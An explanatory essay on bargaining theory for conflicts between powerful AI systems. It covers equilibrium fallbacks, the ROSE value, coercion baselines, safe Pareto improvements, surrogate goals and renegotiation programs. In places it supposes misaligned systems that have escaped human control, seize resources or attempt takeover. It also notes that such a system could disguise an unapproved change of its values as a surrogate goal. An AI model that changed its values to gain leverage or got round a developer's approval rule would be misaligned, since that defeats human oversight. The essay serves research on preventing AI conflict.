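In the hold-or-strike game, the only equilibrium after failed talks is for both to hold, which restores the fallback of 30 and 20 and the deal of 55 to 45. B gets half a unit less from the deal than with Nash's threats, but a breakdown leaves it with 20 instead of minus 4, so B is better off without threats if more than about 2% of negotiations fail.

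The choice of fallback matters more when one side can do far more harm than the other. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Under the coco value, she would get $4,750. With an equilibrium fallback, she gets nothing, because if talks failed she would have no reason to spend $500 pressing the button.

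Many games have more than one equilibrium. In Chicken, suppose each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go straight while the other swerves. If the drivers can pay each other, they have 12 to share. Splitting the gain over the fallback equally gives 8.5 to the driver who goes straight in the fallback and 3.5 to the other, so they have to bargain over which equilibrium is the fallback.

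A correlated equilibrium helps a little. Each party acts on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither gains by deviating from the plan. Computers can find correlated equilibria quickly, whereas Nash equilibria are hard to compute. If a fair coin determines who swerves, the deal is 6 each. But using a coin weighted nine to one is also a correlated equilibrium, and the deal is then 8 to 4. The symmetry of Chicken is a reason to choose the fair coin, but two AI systems with different goals and resources would have no such symmetry to rely on.

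An equilibrium fallback also gives agents a reason to change what they want before they bargain. Suppose more training could give A some satisfaction from carrying out a strike. Satisfaction worth 4.9 units would change nothing, because A loses 5 units by striking. At 5.1 units, A would strike if talks failed, so the fallback would become 30.1 for A and 0 for B, and A's share of the deal would jump from 55 to about 65. If B made itself spiteful too, the deal would return to 55 and 45, but both would now want to strike if talks failed. The incentive alone is not a decisive objection, since other bargaining rules also give agents reasons to misstate or alter their preferences. The jump is a more specific fault, because a small error about A's tastes can make B wrong about the deal by about 10 units.

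### Three parties with no stable deal

Treutlein shows that an equilibrium fallback can fail altogether with three players. Each player's choice produces a payoff for every player, and a player's total payoff is the sum of what it receives from all three choices. Player 3's best option produces 5 for itself. Players 1 and 2 have three options each, and the table lists what each option produces for players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

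| Option | Chosen by player 1 | Chosen by player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue own goal | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |
| Pursue a goal players 1 and 2 share | 4, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Compromise with player 3 | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, all three pursue their own goals and get 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 both choose the compromise, the payoffs are 6, 6 and 17, so everyone gains. But players 1 and 2 can ignore player 3 and get 8 each from the goal they share. A stable deal would have to give each of them 8 and player 3 at least its fallback of 15. No such deal exists, because player 3 gets only 5 when the other two get 8 each. Using the equilibrium as the fallback is too generous to player 3, since it assumes the other two won't cooperate with each other.

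Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium, and suggests a more pessimistic fallback. Each player would assume that the others form whatever alliances are worst for it, but that they act for their own benefit and make no threats. That makes each player's fallback 5 in this example. Treutlein offers this as a way to get a stable deal, and one exists here, with payoffs of 8, 8 and 5. But Nash's rule selects 7, 7 and 11, where the product of the gains is largest, so players 1 and 2 would still do better by leaving.

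### The ROSE value

Treutlein also names the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a rule from 2022, as worth examining. The idea is easiest to see when only one party can act. Suppose Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him and nothing to Alice, while another is worth $30 to him and $60 to her. Alice offers Bob $11.01 to take the second action, which leaves him a cent better off than his favourite would, and she keeps $48.99.

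For cases like this, the rule's designer proved that only the rule's division meets five conditions: the parties waste nothing, each gets at least what it could guarantee itself, duplicate actions don't change the division, Bob never loses by gaining an action, and he gains nothing from being able to hurt Alice without hurting himself.

When both parties can act, each takes the first move in turn:

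1. A commits to an action. Left alone, B would respond in whatever way was best for B. A pays B the least that will persuade it to respond in the way that produces the largest total. A chooses its action so as to keep as much as possible after this payment. Call that amount *p*.
2. B then offers A exactly *p*, plus a token sum, to join in the best plan open to the two of them. The plan produces *T*, so B keeps *T* − *p*.
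3. The parties swap roles. B can keep *q* by moving first, which leaves A with *T* − *q*.
4. Each party's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

A therefore gets *T*/2 + (*p* − *q*)/2, and B gets *T*/2 + (*q* − *p*)/2. This is Nash's formula for transferable utility, with *p* and *q* in place of the fallbacks.

In the example with 100 units of compute, suppose an action can include naming the terms of the deal. If A moves first, it demands 80. B gets 20 whether it accepts or refuses, so a token extra amount is enough to make it agree, and *p* is 80. If B moves first, it demands 70, because A can get 30 by refusing. A therefore gets 50 + (80 − 70)/2 = 55 and B gets 45, the same as under Nash's rule without threats.

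For larger groups, the designer first tried dividing the parties into two opposing teams in every possible way, as the coco value does. This fails when, for example, a bomb in a shared house counts as a player that loses $1 if it doesn't explode, and the residents would lose much more if it does. The team method gives the bomb a negative payoff, although it could guarantee itself zero by exploding. Averaging over every order in which the parties could move avoids this problem by giving each party at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

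### What a means of harm earns

The designer also proved that letting parties destroy some of each other's payoffs, without reducing their own, leaves everyone's ROSE value unchanged. The result holds for any game with any number of parties, where each party can add this harm to any of its actions, up to a finite limit. The limits can differ, so one party might be able to do great harm and another none.

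To see why, suppose A has a button that destroys 20 of B's units. If A moves first and presses it, B gets 0 by refusing, so A can leave B with 0. But the total has also fallen from 100 to 80, so A still keeps 80. When B moves first, A picks its best reply, and pressing the button doesn't increase A's payoff. ROSE values also change only gradually as payoffs change. If A's strike hit B regardless of what B did, the taste for striking that moved the equilibrium deal by 10 units would move the ROSE deal by about a tenth of a unit.

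The result covers only unconditional harm, which B suffers whatever it does. In the hold-or-strike game, A strikes only if talks fail, so its threat is conditional, and conditional threats do benefit the side that makes them. If A moves first, it can demand all 100 units and commit to destroying B's 20 if B refuses. B gets 0 either way, so *p* rises to 100 and A's deal to 65. The next table shows A's deal if A loses nothing by harming B and B has no threat of its own.

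| Units of B's payoff A can destroy | Coco value | ROSE value, unconditional harm | ROSE value, conditional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| 60 | 85 | 55 | 65 |
| 120 | 115 | 55 | 65 |

A gains as much from the first 20 units of conditional harm under the ROSE value as under the coco value. Under the ROSE value, further harm gains A nothing, because B would already rather give up all 100 units than refuse, and A can't demand more than that. The coco value has no such limit, so in the last row B gives A all 100 units and owes another 15.

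The designer of the ROSE value admits that it is not immune to conditional threats. In the designer's example, one party develops a threat that would gain it $10 and cost the other party $100 if carried out. When the threatening party moves first, the other party pays it $10 and keeps the rest of the surplus. This happens half the time, so the threatening party gains $5 on average, whereas the coco value would award it $55. Under the ROSE value, the gain from a threat is proportional to what the threatening party would get from carrying it out and does not increase with the harm to the other party.

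### When a worse breakdown leaves the deal alone

Under the ROSE value, the disagreement point matters only because it limits what each side can demand. If each party already prefers the other's favourite agreement to the disagreement point, making the disagreement point worse does not change the outcome.

In the earlier example of a pie shared between a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one, the risk-neutral agent got 67% under Nash's rule and 62% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The ROSE rule gives it about 56%. Because utility isn't transferable in this example, the ROSE calculation uses an imaginary currency whose exchange rate matches the slope of the Pareto frontier at the point of agreement. If failure to agree would leave the risk-neutral agent with a payoff of −1 instead of 0, its share falls to 33% under Nash's rule and 46% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but stays at about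 56% under the ROSE rule.

In the compute example the fallback does matter, because A would refuse any deal that gave it less than 30 units and B would refuse any that gave it less than 20. If both fallbacks dropped to zero or below, the split would be 50 to 50, however much further either one fell. When both systems can make failure that bad for each other, the one that can threaten more harm therefore gets no larger share.

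Every ROSE deal gives both parties at least as much as they would expect from tossing a coin to decide who dictates the terms, with the loser free to walk away. Nash's rule can give a party less than this, as it did when it gave the first agent 33% of the pie.

However, the ROSE rule doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose two parties rate outcomes from 0 to 1, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. Each has a favourite option, worth 1 to it and 0 to the other. There are also two compromises, each worth 0.9 to a different party and 0.6 to the other, and the parties can choose any lottery among the four options. Nash's rule selects an even lottery between the compromises. That lottery satisfies the ROSE rule, but so does each compromise by itself, so each party can hold out for the compromise it prefers. The designer suggests bargaining again over which answer to adopt, and expects each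 round to leave less to argue about, but has not proved this. The designer was also unable to prove that every game without transferable utility has a ROSE solution. Unlike the coco value, the rule has no version for parties with private information.

### Telling a threat from a trade

Conditional threats are hard to exclude because ordinary trade has the same form. In an earlier example, one player could give up $1 so that another received $101, and the coco value was $50 each. If the first player can only choose whether to help, the ROSE rule repays its $1 and the other player keeps the $100 gain. Likewise, a baker gets only a cent for a loaf that would otherwise be thrown away, however hungry the customer is. If the baker can instead refuse to sell below a stated price, the rule splits the gain evenly. But refusing to sell unless the customer pays is formally the same kind of commitment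 as A's strike.

Defence also involves conditional harm. If B guards its data centres so that A would lose by raiding them, the guards harm A only if A raids. Under a rule that gave no weight to any conditional harm, B could not benefit from its guards.

Anyone who wants to reward the baker and the guards but not the strike therefore has to say what separates them. The usual answer is that a threat, unlike an offer, would leave someone worse off than a baseline, which is how they would fare by default. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick has focused on how the victim's situation changes, and such accounts typically assume a baseline. The baseline is easy to find for Alice and Bob, who each start with $10,000, but harder to find in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia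 of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes an account on which Smith would be coercing Jones by charging him a fee to give up television, if Jones strongly disapproved of Smith watching it. It also mentions Alan Wertheimer's view that several baselines are useful, depending on what is at issue. That may suit a court, but two bargainers would still not know which baseline to use.

One candidate for the default is what A would do if it knew that no deal was possible. By this test, a photographer who tries to sell an adulterous couple pictures of themselves is an extortionist if the photographer took the pictures for that purpose, but perhaps not if the couple just happened to be in the shot. But if only photographers who work near places where such couples meet can make a living, the others will change jobs, and those who remain can truthfully say that they always work there. The test may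 then fail to count them as extortionists. An equilibrium fallback has much the same weakness, since it ignores harm that A would inflict only to improve its deal but counts any harm that A would do anyway.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, proposes a stricter baseline, rejecting both the threat point and the outcome of non-cooperative behaviour as starting points for bargaining. He excludes any advantage one party gains by making another worse off. Suppose A could seize 10 of B's units by using up 4 of its own. If talks failed, A would do this even with no hope of a better deal, so the equilibrium fallback would be 36 for A and 10 for B, and the deal would be 63 to 37. Gauthier would instead start from the original holdings of 30 and 20, if those were acceptable.

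Gauthier's case for giving threats no weight doesn't depend on the parties caring about each other, so two misaligned systems could accept it. As Torek explains it in *Liberties, Not Rights* (1994), a deal that rewards past predation rests on the threat of returning to predation, and that threat is empty because returning would benefit nobody. Rewarding predation would also encourage others to prey first and bargain later.

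Torek accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that rational parties won't bargain from a coercive starting position, but denies that this determines what each party starts with. Gauthier decides whether one person has gained at another's expense by asking how well each would have done if the other had been absent. Torek imagines a good that falls from the sky by chance, some on one person and some on another. If the second person were absent, the first could pick up everything. The first person can therefore take the second's portion without ending up better off than in the second's absence, so Gauthier's principle permits it. Similarly, if A would have had all 50 units without B, the principle doesn't protect B's 20.

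The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related dilemma for theories that try to derive morality from agreements among rational agents. If such a theory uses moral norms to fix the starting position, it is unclear what the agreement contributes. If it sets no limits on the starting position, the result may be what John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Systems with unrelated goals may have no shared norms to draw on.

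*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues that extortion and trade offers differ mainly in the default. The Cold War superpowers are its example of a case with no clear default, because neither could leave the contest or ignore the other. Between two such rivals, extortion is essentially the same as threatening to blow up a deal. Agent-4 and Elara-3 are in much the same position in the AI Futures Project's scenario. They might still settle on a default that neither can justify, such as whatever each controls when they first make contact, because knowing the default in advance would let both plan around it. But if they could predict when contact would happen, each would have a reason to seize as much as it could beforehand.

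## Proposals to keep the deal and make failure less harmful

In Nash's model, a side can get a better deal by making threats, and the model's critics want a rule that prevents this. Two AI systems with unrelated goals may never agree on which is right. Together with co-authors, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, have developed a proposal that doesn't require the systems to settle that disagreement. Each side keeps its bargaining power, including the power to threaten. The only change is that both sides do less damage when talks fail.

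In the hold-or-strike game, the threat point was 5 for A and −4 for B, and the deal was 54.5 to 45.5. If the two systems could replace this threat point with 28 for A and 19 for B, A's payoff there would still be 9 higher than B's, so Nash's formula would give the same deal. If talks failed one time in ten, each system would gain 2.3 units on average from the change.

| | Talks succeed (90%) | Talks fail (10%) | Expected payoffs (A, B) |
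|---|---|---|---|
| Real strikes | 54.5, 45.5 | 5, −4 | 49.55, 40.55 |
| Milder fallback | 54.5, 45.5 | 28, 19 | 51.85, 42.85 |

As with equal harm, equal relief is neutral only if the systems split the surplus evenly. If A got 60% of the surplus, the milder fallback would cut A's deal from 64.4 to 59.8 and leave A worse off on average. A's deal would stay at 64.4 only if A received 60% of the total increase in fallback payoffs. Picking a neutral fallback therefore requires knowing how the parties bargain, which they may not know in advance themselves.

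### What makes an improvement safe

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the first formal account in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain better than it could.

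Each country's commission can demand the desert or not, and it can send an army or only the country's leader. Because a country with an army can invade a country without one, both commissions will choose armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

The parliaments can do better by changing the game the commissions play. They forbid armies and tell the commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were a war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

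| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only real difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed leader.

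To state the definition exactly, write *G* for the original game, *G*′ for the modified one and Π for the delegates' way of playing, which nobody has to know. *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every party *i*,

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty,

where *u*ᵢ measures what the party really cares about. This requires no estimate of how likely war is. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and the change would raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments would also be right to make the change if they had no idea what the commissions would do.

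Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that removing an option doesn't change how they play if another option is better whatever the other side does. This removes the unarmed options from the original game. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption requires predicting who will get the desert, so they are easier to accept than a theory of bargaining. The second could fail if context matters, for instance if a commission finds it easier to be stubborn when no soldiers are involved.

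*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The outsider can sometimes show that one game is better without predicting how the players would play either. This could help a developer who sets the rules under which AI systems negotiate.

However, the improvement is safe only for the parties. Two companies could use the same method to call off a price war at their customers' expense. Humans would probably be glad if two misaligned systems simulated a war instead of fighting one with biological weapons, but the definition does not guarantee that an improvement for the systems is safe for humans.

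### Surrogate goals

The oldest version of the idea, the surrogate goal, needs only one party to change itself. A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent or its principal cares about. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

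In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob could extort money by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her.

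In the compute example, suppose A comes to dislike such an object as much as losing 20 units. B threatens to make the object instead of striking, and would lose as much by doing so as by striking. B's threat is as strong as before, so the deal stays at 54.5 to 45.5. But if bargaining breaks down, A has 25 units of compute instead of 5. If A simply knew that its fallback had risen to 25, it would hold out for 64.5 under Nash's formula. The surrogate goal prevents this because A really does dislike the object.

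B needs a reason to switch to the new threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests slightly reducing what B loses by carrying it out, while A remains just as likely to give in to it. An agent could adopt this as a bargaining policy without changing its goals more broadly. A could also make the surrogate goal slightly more important than the original, but it would then get a worse deal. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses Nash's rule to model this problem. If the target would lose *T* and the threatener *C* when a threat is carried out, and α is the threat's credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, the target pays α(*T* − *C*)/2. With a fully credible threat, A would pay one unit more if it valued the object at 22 units instead of 20.

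Baumann lists several other conditions. The new goal shouldn't distract the agent from its ordinary work, which is why he chose an object that almost never occurs. The agent could also care about the object only when someone makes it as a threat, but then it would need a reliable way to tell threats from trade. The two goals should be unrelated, so that a single act can't harm both. And Bob has to believe that Alice has changed her goal, although once she has, she would rather hide it. Baumann suggests that AI systems might solve this problem by simulating each other, or that developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

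The hardest condition to meet is probably that the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If threats become more attractive, A will face more of them. If they become less attractive, threateners may punish A for the change by attacking its original goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If B knows that the platinum sphere is expensive to make but A doesn't, B will go back to striking data centres. The method also works only for harm that B does for leverage, so it wouldn't help if B wanted A's data centres for itself.

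### Simulated conflict

Systems that want the same resources can bargain as they otherwise would but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If A and B hold 50 units between them, and running and checking the simulation uses up 3, they have 47 left to divide. If the simulation shows that real strikes would leave A 9 units ahead, A takes 28 and B takes 19.

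The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though it expects important differences. A lottery can serve a similar purpose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. They agree to a lottery in which the first party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

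Replacing a war with a lottery that has the same odds can still change the deal. In Gatlen's example, a fight would give Agent-5 a 40% chance of survival and its rival 10%, while Nash's rule gave them 65% and 35%. If failed talks led to a lottery with the same four-to-one odds, Agent-5 would have an 80% chance and no reason to accept 65%. The rival would be left with 20%, so it would do better to keep the risk of a real war unless it thought talks had more than a 60% chance of failing. The lottery is sure to help both only if Agent-5 keeps bargaining as though a real war would follow.

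### Programs that renegotiate

Simulated conflict is one case of a more general method. DiGiovanni and colleagues suppose that each party submits a program to bargain for it, and that the programs can read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy, its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
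2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, they carry out the default outcome.

In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Renegotiation programs would make the same demands just as firmly, but if those demands conflicted, they could settle for the third slot.

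Even the improved outcome can be bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then both attempt a takeover without using the device.

Renegotiation could reproduce the original dispute, because the parties may propose different improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. In the compute example, A might insist on a fallback of 30 and 17, which would move the deal 2 units in A's favour.

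DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the breakdown, and it can adjust the set after reading the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Their main theorem is that, given certain beliefs, no agent expects to lose by widening its set far enough to guarantee a minimum for both sides. Each agent's minimum is its worst payoff on the Pareto frontier, which is 1 for each principal in the scheduling example.

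The argument works at this level because B gains nothing by holding out for what it would get by giving in completely, so A can safely offer it that much. If A offered more, B would have a reason to reject A's favourite deal and wait for the larger offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents don't always have an incentive to go beyond this minimum.

The guarantee is therefore weak in the compute example. If the systems could agree on any division of the 100 units, the worst efficient outcome for either one would be to get nothing. B's fallback would rise from −4 to 0 and A's would stay at 5, far below 19 and 28. The theorem protects agents against outcomes worse than surrender, which would matter a great deal to systems that could destroy each other, but A and B could still waste most of the compute.

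### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to agents that can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. The agents must also break ties in favor of accepting more outcomes. The most contentious assumption is that each agent is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for example by accepting fewer outcomes in return.

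In the 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues called their assumptions about beliefs mild. Lukas Finnveden then found a problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes in its 2026 research agenda. The programs in the paper offer the minimum to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively it renegotiates. A counterpart therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive, but the paper assumes the agents are certain this won't happen. The natural fix is to withdraw the offer from a counterpart that bargains harder because of it. The agenda says this looks straightforward, but nobody has yet confirmed that it works formally.

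The paper's online summary was revised on 4 July 2026 to tone down its strong statements about how plausible the assumptions are. It now describes the assumptions about beliefs as arguably strong. The theorem still proves that agents with the right beliefs would avoid the worst conflicts, but there is less reason to expect that real systems would have those beliefs.

### The temptation to demand more

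If failure becomes less harmful, an agent has less reason to avoid it. In the compute example, the milder fallback stops being worthwhile for both systems if it raises the chance of breakdown from 10% to more than about 19%. B may also refuse to take part if it expects A to respond by demanding more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two candidate conditions for ruling this out. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the improvement. B then loses nothing by taking part, because refusing wouldn't make A demand less. Under foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

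An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known B would refuse to take part. A demands more because it expects failure to be less harmful, and if B does refuse, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Researchers haven't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, but it would at least ensure that a failed attempt to make conflict milder didn't also make it more likely.

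The critic Vojtěch Kovařík thinks that this kind of foreknowledge is very hard to prevent. In his example, merchants send caravans through bandit country and promise to treat an unarmed demand like an armed one, so the bandits leave their weapons at home. A caravan gets −2 by resisting armed bandits and 3 by giving in to them. It gets 9 by resisting unarmed bandits and 4 by giving in. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, a merchant does best by telling every caravan to resist, and bandits who foresee this will bring their weapons. This can happen without anyone planning it, because merchants who happen to send stubborn caravans will prosper and others will copy them.

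Oesterheld has replied that some agents can avoid the problem. An agent that changes its own goals immediately makes every later decision with the new goals, so it minds a surrogate loss as much as a real one. Two people in a dispute could also pay their lawyers according to the payoffs in the modified game. The lawyers would then have no reason to bargain harder, although each client might be tempted to hire a tougher lawyer. Kovařík accepts that highly capable AI systems might be able to make such commitments. He is more worried about a world in which many companies and governments send AI systems to negotiate for them and keep choosing the ones that get results. That objection seems right for the near future, but it is less persuasive for two systems that have already escaped human control and can rewrite themselves.

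The other side must also be able to check that demands haven't changed. The theorem about renegotiation programs assumes that B can see exactly how A would have bargained if B had refused to take part. A surrogate goal might be easier to verify, since B would only have to confirm that A's goals had changed and that A had left all the bargaining to its modified self. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards.

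### Improvements that leave incentives unchanged

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, address the temptation problem differently. They change all of the real payoffs together, so nobody has to ignore that failure has become less harmful. In their version of Chicken, one player has an extra option that it would never choose, but that would create more total value than any other outcome. The players use the spare value to halve every payoff and add 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, and 4 instead of 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 instead of 1, while the other still gets 5. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change anyone's incentives, so fully informed players should drive as before.

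Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. They found that letting players pay each other made these improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

A and B can't use this method by themselves, because every agreement already divides all 100 units and leaves nothing to raise the payoffs from agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a claim on what the systems produce if talks fail. The systems would commit to cooperate even then, producing the full 100 units, but they would keep only the 5 and −4 that real strikes would have left them. The other 99 would go to the outsider who had bought the claim beforehand. With a 10% chance of breakdown, that claim is worth 9.9 units. If the systems sell it at that price and split the proceeds, their expected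 payoffs rise to 54.5 and 45.5.

The systems receive the proceeds whatever happens, so their incentives stay the same. But the buyer would profit from a breakdown, so it must have no way to influence the talks, and nobody must be able to infer anything from the price until the talks are over. Two systems that together control most of the world's compute might not find such a buyer.

### A gap in the justification

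Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the case for his own proposal. He and Conitzer show that the parliaments do better with the modified game than by telling their commissions to play the original one, but not that the modified game is better than everything else a parliament could do. For example, Aliceland might order its commission to demand the desert with an army no matter what, and announce this before Bobbesia has decided anything. If that would work, the fact that both countries could improve on the default gives Aliceland no reason to cooperate.

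One response is to look for changes that improve any strategy, including aggressive ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees the work on renegotiation programs as an attempt to do this. If A wants to demand 70 units and refuse to lower that demand, it can put the demand into a renegotiation program and still avoid real strikes if B refuses. This narrows the gap, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

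The other response is to separate the decisions by having an agent adopt a surrogate goal before it considers other commitments. Any aggressive commitment it makes later then puts only the surrogate goal at risk. An agent that has already committed to an aggressive demand may be too late to do this, because it set the demand before it had anything to lose from threats against the surrogate.

### Would capable systems do this anyway?

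If these methods benefit everyone, highly capable AI systems might be expected to discover and use them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that this is likely. Its worry is that people or early AI systems could rule out the methods by mistake before anyone has thought them through, for instance by making crude commitments that don't allow for renegotiation. (Two systems can lock in incompatible demands before either has seen what the other has done.)

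In one of its examples, developers try to prevent misalignment by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all the humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal, and the system would face further threats without one. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted, but a misaligned system could then try to pass off some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

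The agenda's practical proposals are modest. The group wants to find cases in which current language models endorse commitments that would rule out safe improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep such improvements possible where that takes little effort. It reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of context. It acknowledges that training models to avoid such commitments could backfire, for example by making them delay helpful commitments.

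The case for keeping the option open depends only on some chance that the methods work and that a careless commitment could rule them out, not on the disputed theorem. The case for building surrogate goals into AI systems now is much weaker, because nobody yet knows how to keep threats equally attractive or which independence condition the other side would insist on.

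## What the fallback is when it would be open conflict

A party needs some idea of what would happen if talks failed before it can insist on a fallback or soften one. This is simple if each system would act independently with the compute it already has. If the systems would fight, at least four different outcomes could serve as the fallback, and disagreements about threats are often about which one to use.

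### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, models two sides in dispute over a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and B wins it otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount *cA* and B an amount *cB*, whoever wins. Their fallbacks are therefore

A: *p* − *cA*

B: 1 − *p* − *cB*

The two sides' expected payoffs from war add up to less than 1 whenever fighting costs anything, so some division of the prize is better for both than war. A gains from any share above *p* − *cA*, and B gains as long as A's share is below *p* + *cB*. Fearon calls the interval between these limits the bargaining range, and its width equals the combined cost of war.

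With these fallbacks, Nash's formula picks the middle of the range:

A's share = *p* + (*cB* − *cA*)/2

Suppose A would win a war 60% of the time, and the fighting would do 0.1 of damage to A and 0.2 to B. The fallbacks are then 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and the deal is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. B gets less than its 40% chance of victory because war would hurt B more than A. Other bargaining procedures lead to other points in the range. In one of Fearon's models, A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight over, so A takes 0.8 and B gets 0.2, the same as its fallback.

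Fearon expresses each side's costs relative to how much it values the prize. If B valued the prize half as much but stood to lose the same hardware, its cost would double to 0.4 and A's share would rise to 0.75.

The model assumes that neither side likes to gamble. If both systems cared so much about total control that each one's payoff was the square of its share, A would need a share of at least 0.71 to prefer peace, and B would need at least 0.45. These add up to more than 1, so no split would satisfy both. But they could still draw lots for the whole prize at 60 to 40, which would be the same gamble without the damage of a war.

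A lottery can also allocate a prize that the parties can't split. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really a commitment problem. Whoever loses the lottery could still start the war. Gatlen has the same worry about a lottery to decide which of two AI systems is deleted, because no stronger third party exists to enforce the result.

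### Four fallbacks for one war

Now suppose that during a war, B can also burn the data centres the two systems are fighting over, which would reduce A's payoff by a further 0.3 and B's by a further 0.1.

| Fallback | Payoffs if talks fail (A, B) | Deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's guaranteed minimum | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Equilibrium of the fight | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| Threat point | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.45 |
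| Expected result of the real war | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.4 |

In the equilibrium, B never burns anything, because it would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. At the threat point, B has committed to burning the data centres so that it gets a better deal. The last row is for the case where B would burn them in half of all wars even though this is never its best move, perhaps because its controls fail or it misjudges how the war is going.

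The guaranteed minimum is the weakest candidate here, because no war could give both sides 0.2. A gets 0.2 only if B burns the data centres, and B gets 0.2 only if it doesn't. Each of the other three could be correct, depending on what B would do. A comment on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, suggests using whatever would happen if bargaining broke down. The deal should then be better for both parties than walking away. Other fallbacks don't ensure this, as the earlier example of a deal worse than no talks shows.

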